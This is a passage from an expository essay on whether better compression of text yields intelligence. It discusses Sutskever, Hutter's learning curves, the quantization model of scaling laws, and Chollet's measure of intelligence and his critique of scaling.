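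Sutskever then asks when a learner can be sure that it has got all the help X can give. He calls the shortfall its regret. The shortest program that prints Y with access to X has almost no regret, because at worst it can contain a copy of any rival compressor and run it:

K(Y given X) ≤ rival's code length for Y given X + length of the rival's program

This is a theorem. Sutskever also states, without giving the proof, that compressing X and Y as one file works about as well as compressing Y with access to X. That matters because developers have no good way to consult a huge data set while compressing a small one, but they can easily train a single model on both.

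Applying this argument to neural networks relies on an analogy. A network is a kind of circuit, so each setting of its parameters amounts to a small program, and training searches through these programs. A larger network can express more of them, so Sutskever suggests that it approximates the ideal compressor better and has less regret. But training changes the parameters in small steps and isn't guaranteed to find the shortest program, and he admitted that the theory still needed a lot of hand-waving. Low regret also doesn't make X useful, because even the ideal compressor learns nothing from X if it is random noise.

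Sutskever drew his evidence from images because a simpler theory, that documents contain patterns which usually continue, could explain much of what GPT models do with text. In 2020 OpenAI had trained a model called iGPT to predict the next pixel of a picture. As its predictions improved, a simple classifier that used its internal representations became more accurate at naming the object in the picture. The approach reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On the harder ImageNet collection, it came close to matching the best methods of the time that learned without labels. These results show that predicting pixels and recognizing objects share structure, but not how much structure text shares with any particular task. Sutskever has since changed his emphasis, and in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* he describes a move from an age of scaling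 to an age of research.

Jack Rae, who had led DeepMind's language-model group before he joined OpenAI, stated the general hypothesis in a February 2023 Stanford seminar talk, "Compression for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). According to the abstract in Fu (2023), *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, statistical models that compress their source data better learn more fundamental and general capabilities from it. Rae also described large language models as state-of-the-art lossless compressors. This claim fits the prequential code, which leaves out the parameters, so a large model that learns quickly gives a shorter message than a small one that learns slowly. In the abstract, Rae expects some limitations to persist on the way to optimal compression.

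### Patel's Believer

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents both sides of the dispute as a dialogue. One character, the Believer, argues that the best compression of a physics textbook is an understanding of the physics. A model needs the explanation behind an unfinished argument in the book to predict how it will continue, and some grasp of the characters' psychology to predict the next passage of a short story.

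The Believer offers two pieces of evidence that models acquire such things. First, training on computer code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that they extract a logical structure common to both. This is an example of Sutskever's shared structure, with code as X and reasoning problems as Y. Second, researchers who trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello could reconstruct the board position from the network's internal state, although the training data included no description of the board.

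The Believer also argues from past results. According to the dialogue, performance had improved steadily as computing power grew by eight orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. The Believer sees no reason why progress should stop between mediocre and advanced reasoning. The Skeptic replies that having a good compression is different from being able to produce one. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right.

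### Theorems and conjectures in the argument

Written out step by step, the argument mixes claims of very different strength.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A lower loss on a text means a shorter code for it | Theorem |
| A model whose loss equals the entropy of the text predicts exactly as well as the true source | Theorem |
| Models learn common regularities before rare ones | Observed tendency |
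| Lowering the remaining loss requires facts and reasoning | Conjecture |
| Training will find them with an affordable amount of data and computing power | Conjecture |
| The model can then use them in the tasks people set it | Conjecture |

The second theorem holds because a model's excess loss is zero only when its probabilities match the true ones. This makes the argument seem compelling, since a perfect predictor could not be confused about freezers or pronouns. But the theorem gives no information about what a model learns before its predictions are perfect. A model could remove most of its excess loss by memorizing names, dates and stock phrases, and run out of data or parameters before reasoning became the most efficient way to save another bit.

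Gwern raised this possibility in 2020. He called the argument "logically impeccable" but compared it to a magic trick and to AIXI, which also solves AI in theory but can't run on any computer. A model might need more text than exists before subtle reasoning stood out from the noise, or it might keep absorbing facts forever without learning anything deeper. GPT-3's performance, rather than a proof, changed Gwern's mind.

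Even an ideal predictor has limits. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) recalls that some people hoped to type "The solution to alignment is:" and read off a good answer to the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A perfect predictor of human text would complete the sentence as human writers do, and they have no agreed solution. The hope has some basis, because some text depends on more than its author knew. A table of experimental results depends on how the materials behaved, so predicting it well requires knowing something about them. But training on such text rewards a model only for learning what the experiments recorded.

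The last conjecture in the table concerns the link between loss and ability. As the first section showed, this link is irregular, partly because the loss is an average over all tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also hypothesizes that no simple formula describes how performance changes on every task, and proposes a neural network that forecasts task performance from the losses on individual tokens. A steady fall in the average loss is therefore poor evidence about any one ability.

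### Hutter's learning curves

In *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021), a learner that only memorizes produces the same kind of smooth curve that scaling laws describe. A curve that holds over many orders of magnitude therefore need not come from a single deep process, so its smoothness may not support the conjectures.

In this model, each example consists of a feature, such as a word, and a label that the learner has to predict, such as the word's category. A feature always has the same label. The learner stores every pair it sees, gives the correct label if the feature comes up again, and counts as wrong on any feature it hasn't met. Its expected error after n examples is therefore the probability that the next feature is new:

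E_n = sum over all features i of θ_i · (1 − θ_i)^n

Here θ_i is the probability of feature i, and (1 − θ_i)^n is the probability that it has failed to appear in n examples.

The shape of the curve depends on how common each feature is. In most texts, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common. This pattern is called Zipf's law. Hutter assumes a slightly steeper version, in which θ_i is proportional to i^−(1+α) for some α above zero.

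After n examples, the learner has probably seen every feature with a probability well above 1/n. Setting i^−(1+α) equal to 1/n shows that these are the features up to about rank k = n^(1/(1+α)). The error is the combined probability of all the rarer features, and adding up i^−(1+α) over every rank beyond k gives a total proportional to k^−α. Substituting for k gives the learning curve:

E_n is proportional to n^−β, with β = α/(1+α)

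Halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as many examples. At α = 1, β is 1/2 and the learner needs 4 times the data. At α = 0.1, β is 1/11 and it needs 2^11, or about 2,000, times the data. Hutter's more exact version of the formula gives these errors:

| Examples seen | Error at α = 1 | Error at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 34% |

At α = 0.1, rare features make up so much of the data that after a million examples a third of what the learner meets is still new. If language followed this model, the data exponent of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted would correspond to an α of about 0.39.

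The power law lasts only while there are new features to find. If there are only m features, all equally common, the error after n examples is (1 − 1/m)^n, or roughly e^(−n/m). With 1,000 features, it is 37% after 1,000 examples, 0.7% after 5,000 and 0.005% after 10,000. If some features are more common than others, the error can follow a power law for a long time while the learner picks up the rarer ones. Once only the rarest features are left, the error falls exponentially. Hutter found this pattern in the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but later the error dropped faster than the fitted line.

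The error falls exponentially at the end only in the version without noise, where the floor is zero. When labels are partly random, the error falls to the entropy of the labels instead. The learner also has to estimate probabilities, so for a loss like code length, the excess over that floor eventually shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. That is still much faster than the power laws measured for language models. Hutter conjectures that such small exponents require data of unbounded complexity, which no model of fixed finite size could fully explain.

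This learner never generalizes. After a billion words, it does no better on a new word than it did at the start. Yet its error follows the smooth power law that the Believer takes as a sign of growing understanding. A long tail of separate facts is enough to produce such a curve, so we can't tell from the curve alone whether a model has learned to reason or has only memorized. Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, but he believes it captures at least one true reason why loss falls with data as it does. He leaves open what happens with learners that generalize.

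### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply similar mathematics to skills. They suppose that models learn indivisible pieces, called quanta, such as facts, algorithms or rules of grammar. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. They also suppose that models learn the most often used quanta first, and that frequency of use follows a power law, as in Hutter's model, with the i-th most used quantum needed in proportion to i^−(1+α).

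A model that has learned the first k quanta has an excess loss proportional to k^−α. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, k grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. If the model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the excess loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with Hutter's exponent, α/(1+α). The parameter exponent therefore determines the data exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parameter exponent of 0.34, which implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 they fitted.

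To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a data set of 500 puzzles. Each input has a marker that identifies the puzzle, followed by 100 bits. The network has to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions is odd or even, and each puzzle uses different positions. The puzzles' frequencies in the data followed a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, but the average loss fell smoothly because it combined many of these abrupt gains.

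A network has to find the rule to solve these puzzles, because 100 bits have about 10^30 possible values, too many to store. So a power law appears both when a learner memorizes facts and when it discovers rules, if the facts or rules get rarer in the same way. At α = 0.4, learning ten times as many puzzles takes ten times the parameters and about 25 times the examples.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models trained on about 300 billion tokens. The loss dropped sharply at one model size on a few tokens, but on most it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this only if those tokens depend on many quanta. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model's parameters affected its predictions. Many of the groups reflected a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence.

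If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should fall with rank as a power law. Michaud and colleagues expected a slope of −1.08 from the way Pythia's loss fell with size, and measured −1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But they seem not to have subtracted an irreducible loss when estimating how the loss fell. Hoffmann and colleagues did subtract one, and their exponent would imply a slope of −1.34. Both predicted slopes are within the uncertainty, so the measurement is too rough to be a strong test. Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also note that larger networks learn more from the same data, an effect their theory leaves out.

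*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan et al., 2025) offers a related model, which describes the order of learning in terms of compression. It treats text as the product of a syntax common to all sentences and a growing store of facts that follows a power law. The model is based on the Kolmogorov structure function, which gives the best fit to the data that a model of each permitted length can achieve. A very short model fits best by encoding syntax, because syntax helps with every sentence. Longer models add facts, the most frequent first. Pan and colleagues derive scaling laws for data and model size from this account. Their theory explains the early part of Gwern's ladder and the long tail of facts, but they leave reasoning, on which the argument from the last bits depends, to future work.

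### Exponents from the statistics of language

All these theories attribute scaling laws to the data. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) makes the general claim that deep networks are very general compressors, and that their scaling laws mostly reflect how features of natural data get rarer along a power law. A stronger test would be to predict the exponent of a scaling law from measurements of the text, before training any models on it.

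Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, came close to doing this for the amount of data. They used two properties of a text. One is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. With m preceding tokens, that uncertainty exceeds its eventual floor by an amount proportional to m^−γ. The other is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance m between them grows, which follows the power law m^−δ.

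A model can use a link between distant tokens only if the link stands out from chance patterns in the training text. In a text of P tokens, those chance patterns have a strength of about P^−1/2. Setting m^−δ equal to P^−1/2 gives the longest context that the model can use, which is proportional to P^(1/(2δ)). The excess loss is then proportional to

P^−γ/(2δ)

For example, if δ were 1, four times as much text would double the usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.33 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, so doubling the context there would remove about a fifth of the excess loss.

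The predicted exponents closely matched the learning curves of models trained from scratch on TinyStories and Wikipedia articles. The formula has no constants to adjust, but γ had to be estimated from the losses of trained models because there are far too many possible contexts to count directly.

In this theory, a model improves because it can use more distant context, not because it has seen more rare items. The theory also assumes that the model quickly learns to use the context within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for a table of word sequences, since the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. To learn quickly enough, a learner has to treat similar contexts alike. The match in exponents is therefore some evidence that the networks generalize across contexts, and the shape of a curve could not provide that evidence. It comes from small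 models and two data sets, though, and generalizing from one story to a similar one is modest compared with the reasoning Gwern had in mind.

Another derivation starts from word frequencies. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) argues that Zipf's law leads to a power law for vocabulary growth, then to one for the growth of a text's entropy with its length, and then to scaling laws for data, parameters and computing power. Each step needs its own assumptions, and the derivation doesn't explain why the entropy of language should grow in this way. A power-law curve also doesn't always need a power law in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which networks learning random walks on graphs produced a power-law curve, although the data had no explicit power-law structure.

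### The conditional prediction

These theories explain why gains should continue without new ideas in model design, and why each gain takes more computing power than the last. With the exponents estimated by Hoffmann and colleagues, halving the excess loss takes roughly 90 times as much computing power.

In the quantization model, a skill becomes learnable when it has helped to predict enough of the training text. A skill that helps with one passage in a billion therefore requires a vast data set, and a skill that helps with no passage is never learned, however large the language model. Ability could stop growing because text runs out or the loss nears the entropy floor. It could also stop growing while the loss is still falling, if the only things left to learn are rare facts that few tasks require.

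The argument therefore supports a conditional prediction. If developers increase data and parameters together, a model's loss will keep falling as long as the data contain structure that the model can learn, though each further reduction will take more resources than the last. The model's abilities will keep growing as long as its loss keeps falling and lower loss still improves them.

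## Chollet's account: efficiency at acquiring new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) proposes measuring how little built-in knowledge and training data a system needs to become skilled at something new. He doesn't regard ability at known tasks as intelligence, because developers can produce skill at any fixed task by writing knowledge into a system or giving it enough training data.

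A person who plays chess well must have learned to, since nobody is born knowing how, and could have used the same ability to learn something else. But a chess program may play just as well because its programmers worked out how. Chollet concludes that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks.

### The system, the skill program and the task

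Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces. A skill program is a fixed program for handling one task. The task presents situations to the program, scores its responses and returns feedback. In chess, a situation is a position on the board and a response is a move. An algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the network it produces for one game is a skill program.

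In each round of training, the system writes a skill program, the program responds to a new situation, and the system uses the feedback to update itself. The curriculum is the record of these situations, responses and feedback. When training ends, the system writes one last program, which goes through the evaluation without the system. Skill is this program's average score over all possible evaluations. A system's scope is the set of tasks that the evaluator values and that the system can learn to solve with a suitable curriculum.

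Chollet freezes the program only to measure what the system has learned by a given moment. A person taking a real test keeps adapting, which Chollet would represent as further training without feedback.

A language model can be either the skill program or the intelligent system, depending on the task. If the task is to predict text, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished model is its skill program. If the task is a new puzzle in a prompt, the model itself can be the intelligent system, using the examples in the prompt to work out a solution. Pretraining counts as experience in the first case and as part of the system's starting point in the second. Arguments about whether language models are intelligent mostly concern the second case.

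### Difficulty, priors and experience

Chollet defines his three main quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, which he writes as H. H(s|t) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when given t as input. In the formulas below, Sol is the shortest skill program that reaches the required skill in the evaluation, and TrainSol is the shortest program that would have scored best on the training situations.

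generalization difficulty = H(Sol | TrainSol, initial system) / H(Sol)

This is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write, given TrainSol and the system as it was before training. The difficulty is 0 if TrainSol passes the evaluation, and 1 if TrainSol and the initial system don't help at all. Chollet describes this ratio as the fraction of the solution that TrainSol and the initial system explain, but his formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained. The formula must be right, because he then calls a task difficult when the evaluation requires very different behavior from the simplest behavior that worked in training.

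priors = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)) / H(Sol)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system has at the start. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts, so a model's knowledge of French adds almost nothing to its priors for a puzzle about colored squares. Chollet's measure therefore penalizes a very large model only slightly for its size alone, whereas the Hutter Prize counts every byte of the decompressor, whether or not it helps.

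experience = (1 / H(Sol)) · sum over steps t of [H(Sol | system at t) − H(Sol | system at t, data at t)]

At each step, the bracket measures how much the new data could shorten what remains of the solution for the system in its current state. Noise and repetition of what the system already knows add nothing, but repeating a lesson adds to experience until the system learns it. If one lesson contains a tenth of the solution, a system that learns it immediately has 0.1 added to its experience, while a system that learns nothing from it until the fifth time it sees the lesson has 0.1 added each time, or 0.5 in total. A slow learner's experience can therefore exceed 1.

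### The full measure

For one task and one curriculum, Chollet's measure has the form

skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full version averages this over all tasks in the scope:

intelligence = average over tasks T of [ ω_T · θ_T · sum over curricula C of P(C) · difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Here θ_T is the skill required at task T, ω_T is the value the evaluator places on reaching it, and P(C) is the probability that training follows curriculum C. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that reaches it half the time receives about half the credit. A second version of the formula replaces the required skill with the highest skill the system can reach.

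Suppose two systems learn a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Both always end up with a skill of 1, and the task has a value of 1.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of the solution known at the start | 100 | 800 |
| Bits learned from training on the task | 400 | 100 |
| Bits left unexplained | 500 | 100 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Difficulty | 0.5 | 0.1 |
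| Score | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 |

B could be a model whose pretraining included many similar tasks. It performs as well as A and needs only a quarter as much training on this task, but its score is one ninth of A's. Pretraining lowers the score by increasing the priors and by reducing the difficulty, since the system has less of the solution left to find.

A can solve the task with only half the information in the shortest solution because Chollet doesn't require a system to find that solution. A can instead succeed with a longer program made from what it knows.

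Suppose that A and B are the same model before and after pretraining, and that pretraining raised its skill from 0.2 to 1. The model is now five times as skilled, but its intelligence score has fallen by almost half, from 0.2 (0.2 × 1.0) to 0.11. In the extreme case, the task has a difficulty of 0 for a system that contains the whole solution from the start, so the system scores 0, although the Legg–Hutter measure would give it full credit.

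Pretraining can also raise the score. For example, a slow learner with priors of 0.1, experience of 1.5 and difficulty of 0.3 scores 0.19. If pretraining on other subjects teaches it to learn with less repetition, its priors might rise to 0.2 while its experience falls to 0.5. At the same difficulty, the score rises to 0.43. So we can't tell from the definition alone whether pretraining makes language models more intelligent. That depends on whether it makes them faster at learning tasks it didn't cover.

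### Human tasks and Core Knowledge

Chollet rejects a universal scale such as Legg and Hutter's and ties his measure to tasks that matter to people. He appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that all learners perform equally well on average across all possible problems. A learner can do well on some problems only by making assumptions that would hurt it on others. Human intelligence is also specialized in this sense, and human tasks are the only range people can currently study and assess. Chollet accepts that other kinds of intelligence could exist, and that machines could surpass people on his scale.

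Legg and Hutter's scale also involves a choice, that of the universal machine, although human needs don't determine it.

To compare people and machines fairly, an evaluator has to know what people start with. Chollet considers only innate knowledge about the world, for which he relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology. He leaves out reflexes, such as an infant's grasp, because they are too specific to the human body, and innate learning strategies, because they are part of the intelligence he wants to measure.

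According to this theory, people are born with four systems of assumptions. They expect objects to hold together, to persist, and to affect each other only by contact. They expect some objects to be agents that pursue goals efficiently. They can compare, add and subtract small numbers. They also have a basic sense of distance, direction, and inside versus outside. Chollet expects such knowledge to be limited and largely shared with other animals, because genes acquire information through evolution very slowly, and only about things that stay the same for a long time.

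A fair test would therefore use only these four kinds of knowledge, with no words, arrows or familiar games. In the same paper, Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of colored-grid puzzles designed this way. He wrote that evaluators shouldn't use such a test on systems with more extensive priors. A language model is trained on far more text than any child has read, but only knowledge that helps with the puzzles is relevant, so the restriction matters most if its developers trained it on similar puzzles.

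### Objections to the measure

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, examines the mathematics in a dialogue with an imagined former student. Gurevich admires Chollet's paper and the puzzles but finds the formulas unconvincing, partly because they depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language can add a constant to every Kolmogorov complexity, which matters little for a single long string but can completely change a ratio. If the two lengths in the difficulty formula are 1 bit and 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where both are a million bits longer, it is almost 1.

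Gurevich accepts that one could, in principle, choose a language with as little built-in knowledge as possible. A million-bit constant is also an extreme example, but even a moderate one would affect the result, because the solution to a simple puzzle might be a few lines of code.

The lengths are also uncomputable, and Gurevich gives a short proof that no program can estimate them to within any fixed margin. Compressors provide upper bounds, but these aren't enough because priors depend on the difference between two lengths, and difficulty depends on their ratio. Gurevich adds that Chollet proves no theorems with his definitions. Solomonoff's theory is uncomputable too, but it has a proven bound on the total error of an ideal learner.

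In practice, Chollet recommends that evaluators give all systems the same tasks and about the same prior knowledge, then compare how much experience they need. This avoids the calculation and leaves the formulas as a guide to designing tests. That role fits Gurevich's view that Kolmogorov complexity usually provides motivation and inspiration in work of this kind.

Another objection is that the evaluator chooses the scope and the value of each task. Suppose one system scores 1.0 on spatial tasks and 0.1 on verbal ones, while another scores 0.3 and 0.5. With equal weights, the first system wins 0.55 to 0.40. If verbal tasks count three times as much, the second wins 0.45 to 0.33. Chollet accepts this and requires that any comparison use a scope both systems share. He also says his definition isn't the one true definition of intelligence. In Gurevich's dialogue, the computer scientist Leslie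 Valiant asks what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to, since it would be hard to show that any model matches the broad everyday idea of intelligence. The list of innate knowledge is also unsettled, because the psychologists Gurevich cites allow for a possible fifth system, for social partners.

Many people who use AI don't care how a system got its skill. Dwarkesh Patel pressed Chollet on this in a 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He imagined a company that records every remote worker's screen, trains a model on the recordings, and replaces all of those workers. He asked whether the model would still be only memorizing if it produced trillions of dollars' worth of work. Chollet replied that memorization can automate almost anything as long as the work doesn't change. In his view, a system needs intelligence to deal with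 change and novelty, and nobody can train it in advance on everything it might meet.

Chollet and Patel disagree partly about how much valuable work consists of new problems. Chollet thought programmers face novelty all the time, and predicted in 2024 that there would be more software engineers five years later. Patel thought most jobs consist largely of skills people have practiced. If Patel is right, Chollet's measure could still be a good account of intelligence but a poor guide to what AI can do for the economy.

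### His case against scaling

Chollet told Patel he had been saying for years that scaling up deep learning "will keep paying off" but will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He described a language model as an "interpolative memory", a large curve fitted to its training data. It stores many small programs, such as patterns for solving familiar types of math problem, and retrieves one that fits the prompt. A bigger model trained on more data has more of these programs, so it can do more tasks. But in his view it is no more intelligent, because it still can't build a new program when none of the stored ones fits.

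Chollet dismissed scaling laws because, as he described them, they relate computing power to performance on benchmarks, and a model can pass those benchmarks by memorizing answers or patterns of reasoning. His objection doesn't apply directly to laws such as the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, which predict loss rather than benchmark scores. But it can be adapted to them, because researchers usually measure loss on text that resembles the training data, so a lower loss isn't direct evidence of how a model will handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

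Chollet gives examples of models failing on slightly altered questions. In *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he recalls that early versions of ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weighed the same as one kilo of feathers. The usual version of the riddle, with one kilo of each, had appeared many times in the training data. He told Patel that models could decode a message whose letters had been shifted by three or five places, which are common choices online, but not by nine. A general method for decoding would work equally well for any shift.

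Developers have since fixed many mistakes of this kind, but Chollet doesn't take that as evidence of better understanding. In a June 2024 interview on Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, he said that companies employed thousands of people to correct wrong answers, and that each correction fixed only one query. An intelligent system could correct every similar case after someone explained the mistake once. He granted curve fitting some intelligence, since it turns data into solutions, but called it "a very, very low intelligence type of learning".

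This argument is hard to test with ordinary questions, because a correct answer might come from a general method, a memorized pattern or a worker's correction, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Patel raised an example that seemed to rule out memorization. Google had given its Gemini 1.5 model a dictionary and grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model learned to translate it. Chollet assumed the model had reused a template from its vast training data. He offered ARC as a better test because its puzzles are simple but new. The models of the time did badly on it. The strength of his argument therefore depends heavily on how later models perform on such puzzles.

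Chollet also agreed with Patel that models need fewer and fewer examples to learn as they get larger. This seems to conflict with his claim that scaling adds no intelligence, since he defines intelligence as efficient learning. He answered that a larger model has more building blocks to reuse, which help only when the new material resembles what it has already learned. In terms of his formula, the model needs less experience because more of the solution is in its priors. Whether the score rises depends on whether experience falls by more than priors grow.

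He made another concession when they discussed grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, starts getting new ones right. Chollet explained this through the minimum description length principle, since a general program is shorter than a list of memorized answers, as in the arithmetic example in the last section. He also agreed that a model with limited space has to build its programs from shared parts. But he didn't think this need to compress enabled models to build new programs as needed.

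Many AI researchers shared his doubts about scaling. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, cites a survey of 475 AI experts that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

### Two kinds of abstraction

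To explain these limits, Chollet starts from the idea that new situations are mostly new combinations of familiar parts. The textbook Deep Learning with Python compares this to a kaleidoscope, which makes endless patterns from a few glass beads. An intelligent system has to extract reusable ideas from its experience and recombine them when it meets something new. Chollet thinks that deep learning can extract these ideas, though it needs far too much data to do so, and that a standard model can't recombine them on its own.

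He also distinguishes two ways of forming an abstraction, which suit different problems.

| | Value-centric | Program-centric |
|---|---|---|
| How it compares things | By degree of similarity | By exact match of structure |
| Example | Grouping garden beetles by appearance | Seeing that two pieces of code do the same job |
| What it supports | Perception and intuition | Reasoning and planning |
| Experience needed | A lot | As few as two examples |

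Sorting a list of numbers needs program-centric abstraction. A few lines of code can sort a list of any length. According to Chollet, a neural network trained to sort five numbers needs a huge number of examples, still makes mistakes, and has to be retrained for lists of ten. To recognize handwritten digits, a programmer could write thousands of lines of rules about loops and strokes and get perhaps 90% of the digits right, but a small neural network does better with much less work. Most human thinking combines both kinds of abstraction. A mathematician, for example, uses intuition to choose a promising direction for a proof and exact reasoning to carry it out.

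Chollet acknowledges that the boundary isn't strict. A curve with enough parameters can imitate an exact program, but for a task like sorting, a short program is a much better description under the minimum description length principle.

To supply the missing kind of abstraction, he proposes program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that turns the example inputs into the example outputs. Program synthesis can work from two or three examples, but the number of possible programs grows extremely fast with their length. With 50 possible operations at each step, there are about 10^17 ten-step programs. A neural network that could narrow the choice to three operations at each step would leave only 59,049. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, who set up the ARC Prize together, presented this combination as a way forward in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and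 Program Synthesis* (2024).

### Test-time adaptation and symbolic descent

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasoned at length before answering and performed far better on ARC than earlier language models. The textbook chapter *Future of AI* describes o3 as the first AI model to show signs of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Chollet attributes the change to test-time adaptation, in which a system searches or updates itself while working on a problem. OpenAI hadn't explained how o3 worked, but Simon Willison quotes Chollet's guess that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model to judge which were promising.

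This changed Chollet's view of what systems built on language models could do, but not his view of pretraining. Earlier in 2024, he had told Patel that ordinary language models could not learn during a task, and had praised a competitor on ARC who retrained his model for each puzzle. Patel said that supporters of scaling expected to add this kind of learning to a large model fairly easily. Chollet answered, "It is everything," disagreeing that it was a detail.

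He also thought o3 fell short of human intelligence, partly because its best result cost tens of thousands of dollars per puzzle. In Deep Learning with Python, he argues that the point of intelligence is to succeed with as few resources as possible. The 2019 formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information, so someone could spend a million times as much on computing without changing the score. Chollet had mentioned computing, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that a later version of the measure could include, and his criticism of o3 depends on adding one of them.

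In 2025 Chollet continued to argue that scaling up pretraining wasn't enough. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that the era of simply making models larger was over and that the field was moving toward systems that adapt to new problems. Chollet (2025) wrote in the abstract of his NeurIPS talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

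By then he had left Google after ten years and started a research lab called Ndea with Knoop, as The Decoder reported in *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. In its founding statement, Ndea said its first goal was to merge deep learning with program synthesis. By March 2026 Chollet's stated aim was more radical. He told the podcast Lightcone, in an interview Ndea quoted in April, that the lab was trying to build "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", using a method called symbolic descent. Y Combinator's show notes, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, describe the plan as replacing neural networks with compact symbolic programs.

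The name "symbolic descent" refers to gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which lowers the loss through tiny changes to the parameters. This doesn't work on ordinary programs, because their symbols can't be changed by tiny amounts. Replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, for instance, can change the whole result. Symbolic descent would have to find another way to improve a program step by step, without trying an impossibly large number of alternatives.

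According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automated summary of the interview that misspells the lab's name, Chollet wants to find the shortest symbolic model that explains the data. His reason is the minimum description length principle, which implies that the shortest model is the most likely to generalize. He expects such models to need much less data than neural networks and to run more efficiently, but puts the project's chance of success at only about 10 to 15%. He thinks coding agents have recently succeeded because tests can check their work automatically, rather than because they have greater fluid intelligence.

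According to the same summary, Chollet expects AGI by about 2030 and thinks its core might be a program of fewer than 10,000 lines that draws on a large store of knowledge. In the textbook Deep Learning with Python, which covers events up to the spring of 2025, he expected program synthesis to take off over the next few decades, which might suggest a later date for AGI.

If the summary is accurate, Chollet and Hutter now both want to find the shortest program that explains the data, although they still define intelligence differently. In 2019, Chollet argued that a system that did no more than find the simplest program consistent with its data could do well only on tasks with no generalization difficulty.

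## Whether compressing the past prepares a system for the new

In Hutter's theory, the learner that compresses its past best also predicts best. Chollet argues in his 2019 paper that compression can leave a system unprepared for new situations, because the shortest program that worked in training contains nothing that training didn't require. Whether he is right depends on what the learner compresses and whether it relies on a single program.

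### Chollet's argument against the shortest program

Chollet's example uses labeled points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labeled false and 0.15 labeled true. One of the shortest programs that gets both right is "x > 0". The next point, −0.1, is labeled true, so this program fails. A nearest-neighbor program, which stores every point and copies the label of the closest one, succeeds because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. This program is longer because it includes the stored points.

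Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes a longer program than the shortest one that fits the past. He imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest behavior that would have earned the most candy so far. This child would have skipped games and general knowledge because they earned no candy, and would be badly prepared for later life.

The example shows that the shortest program can fail, but not that storing the data is generally better. With these two points, the nearest-neighbor program gives the same answers as the rule "x > −0.3", because −0.3 is halfway between them. If −0.1 had been false, "x > 0" would have been right and the nearest-neighbor program wrong. Which program is shortest also depends on the programming language, an objection Gurevich raised to Chollet's formulas. If the language had a short command that ran the whole nearest-neighbor program,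 including its stored points, the nearest-neighbor program would be the shortest.

Chollet has a stronger point about what a learner should keep. Suppose a learner has kept only the rule "x > 0" and is then given −0.1 as a true case. It has to move the threshold left, but it can't determine how far because it discarded the point at −0.75. A learner that stored the points can place the threshold between −0.75 and −0.1.

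### Keeping every program that fits

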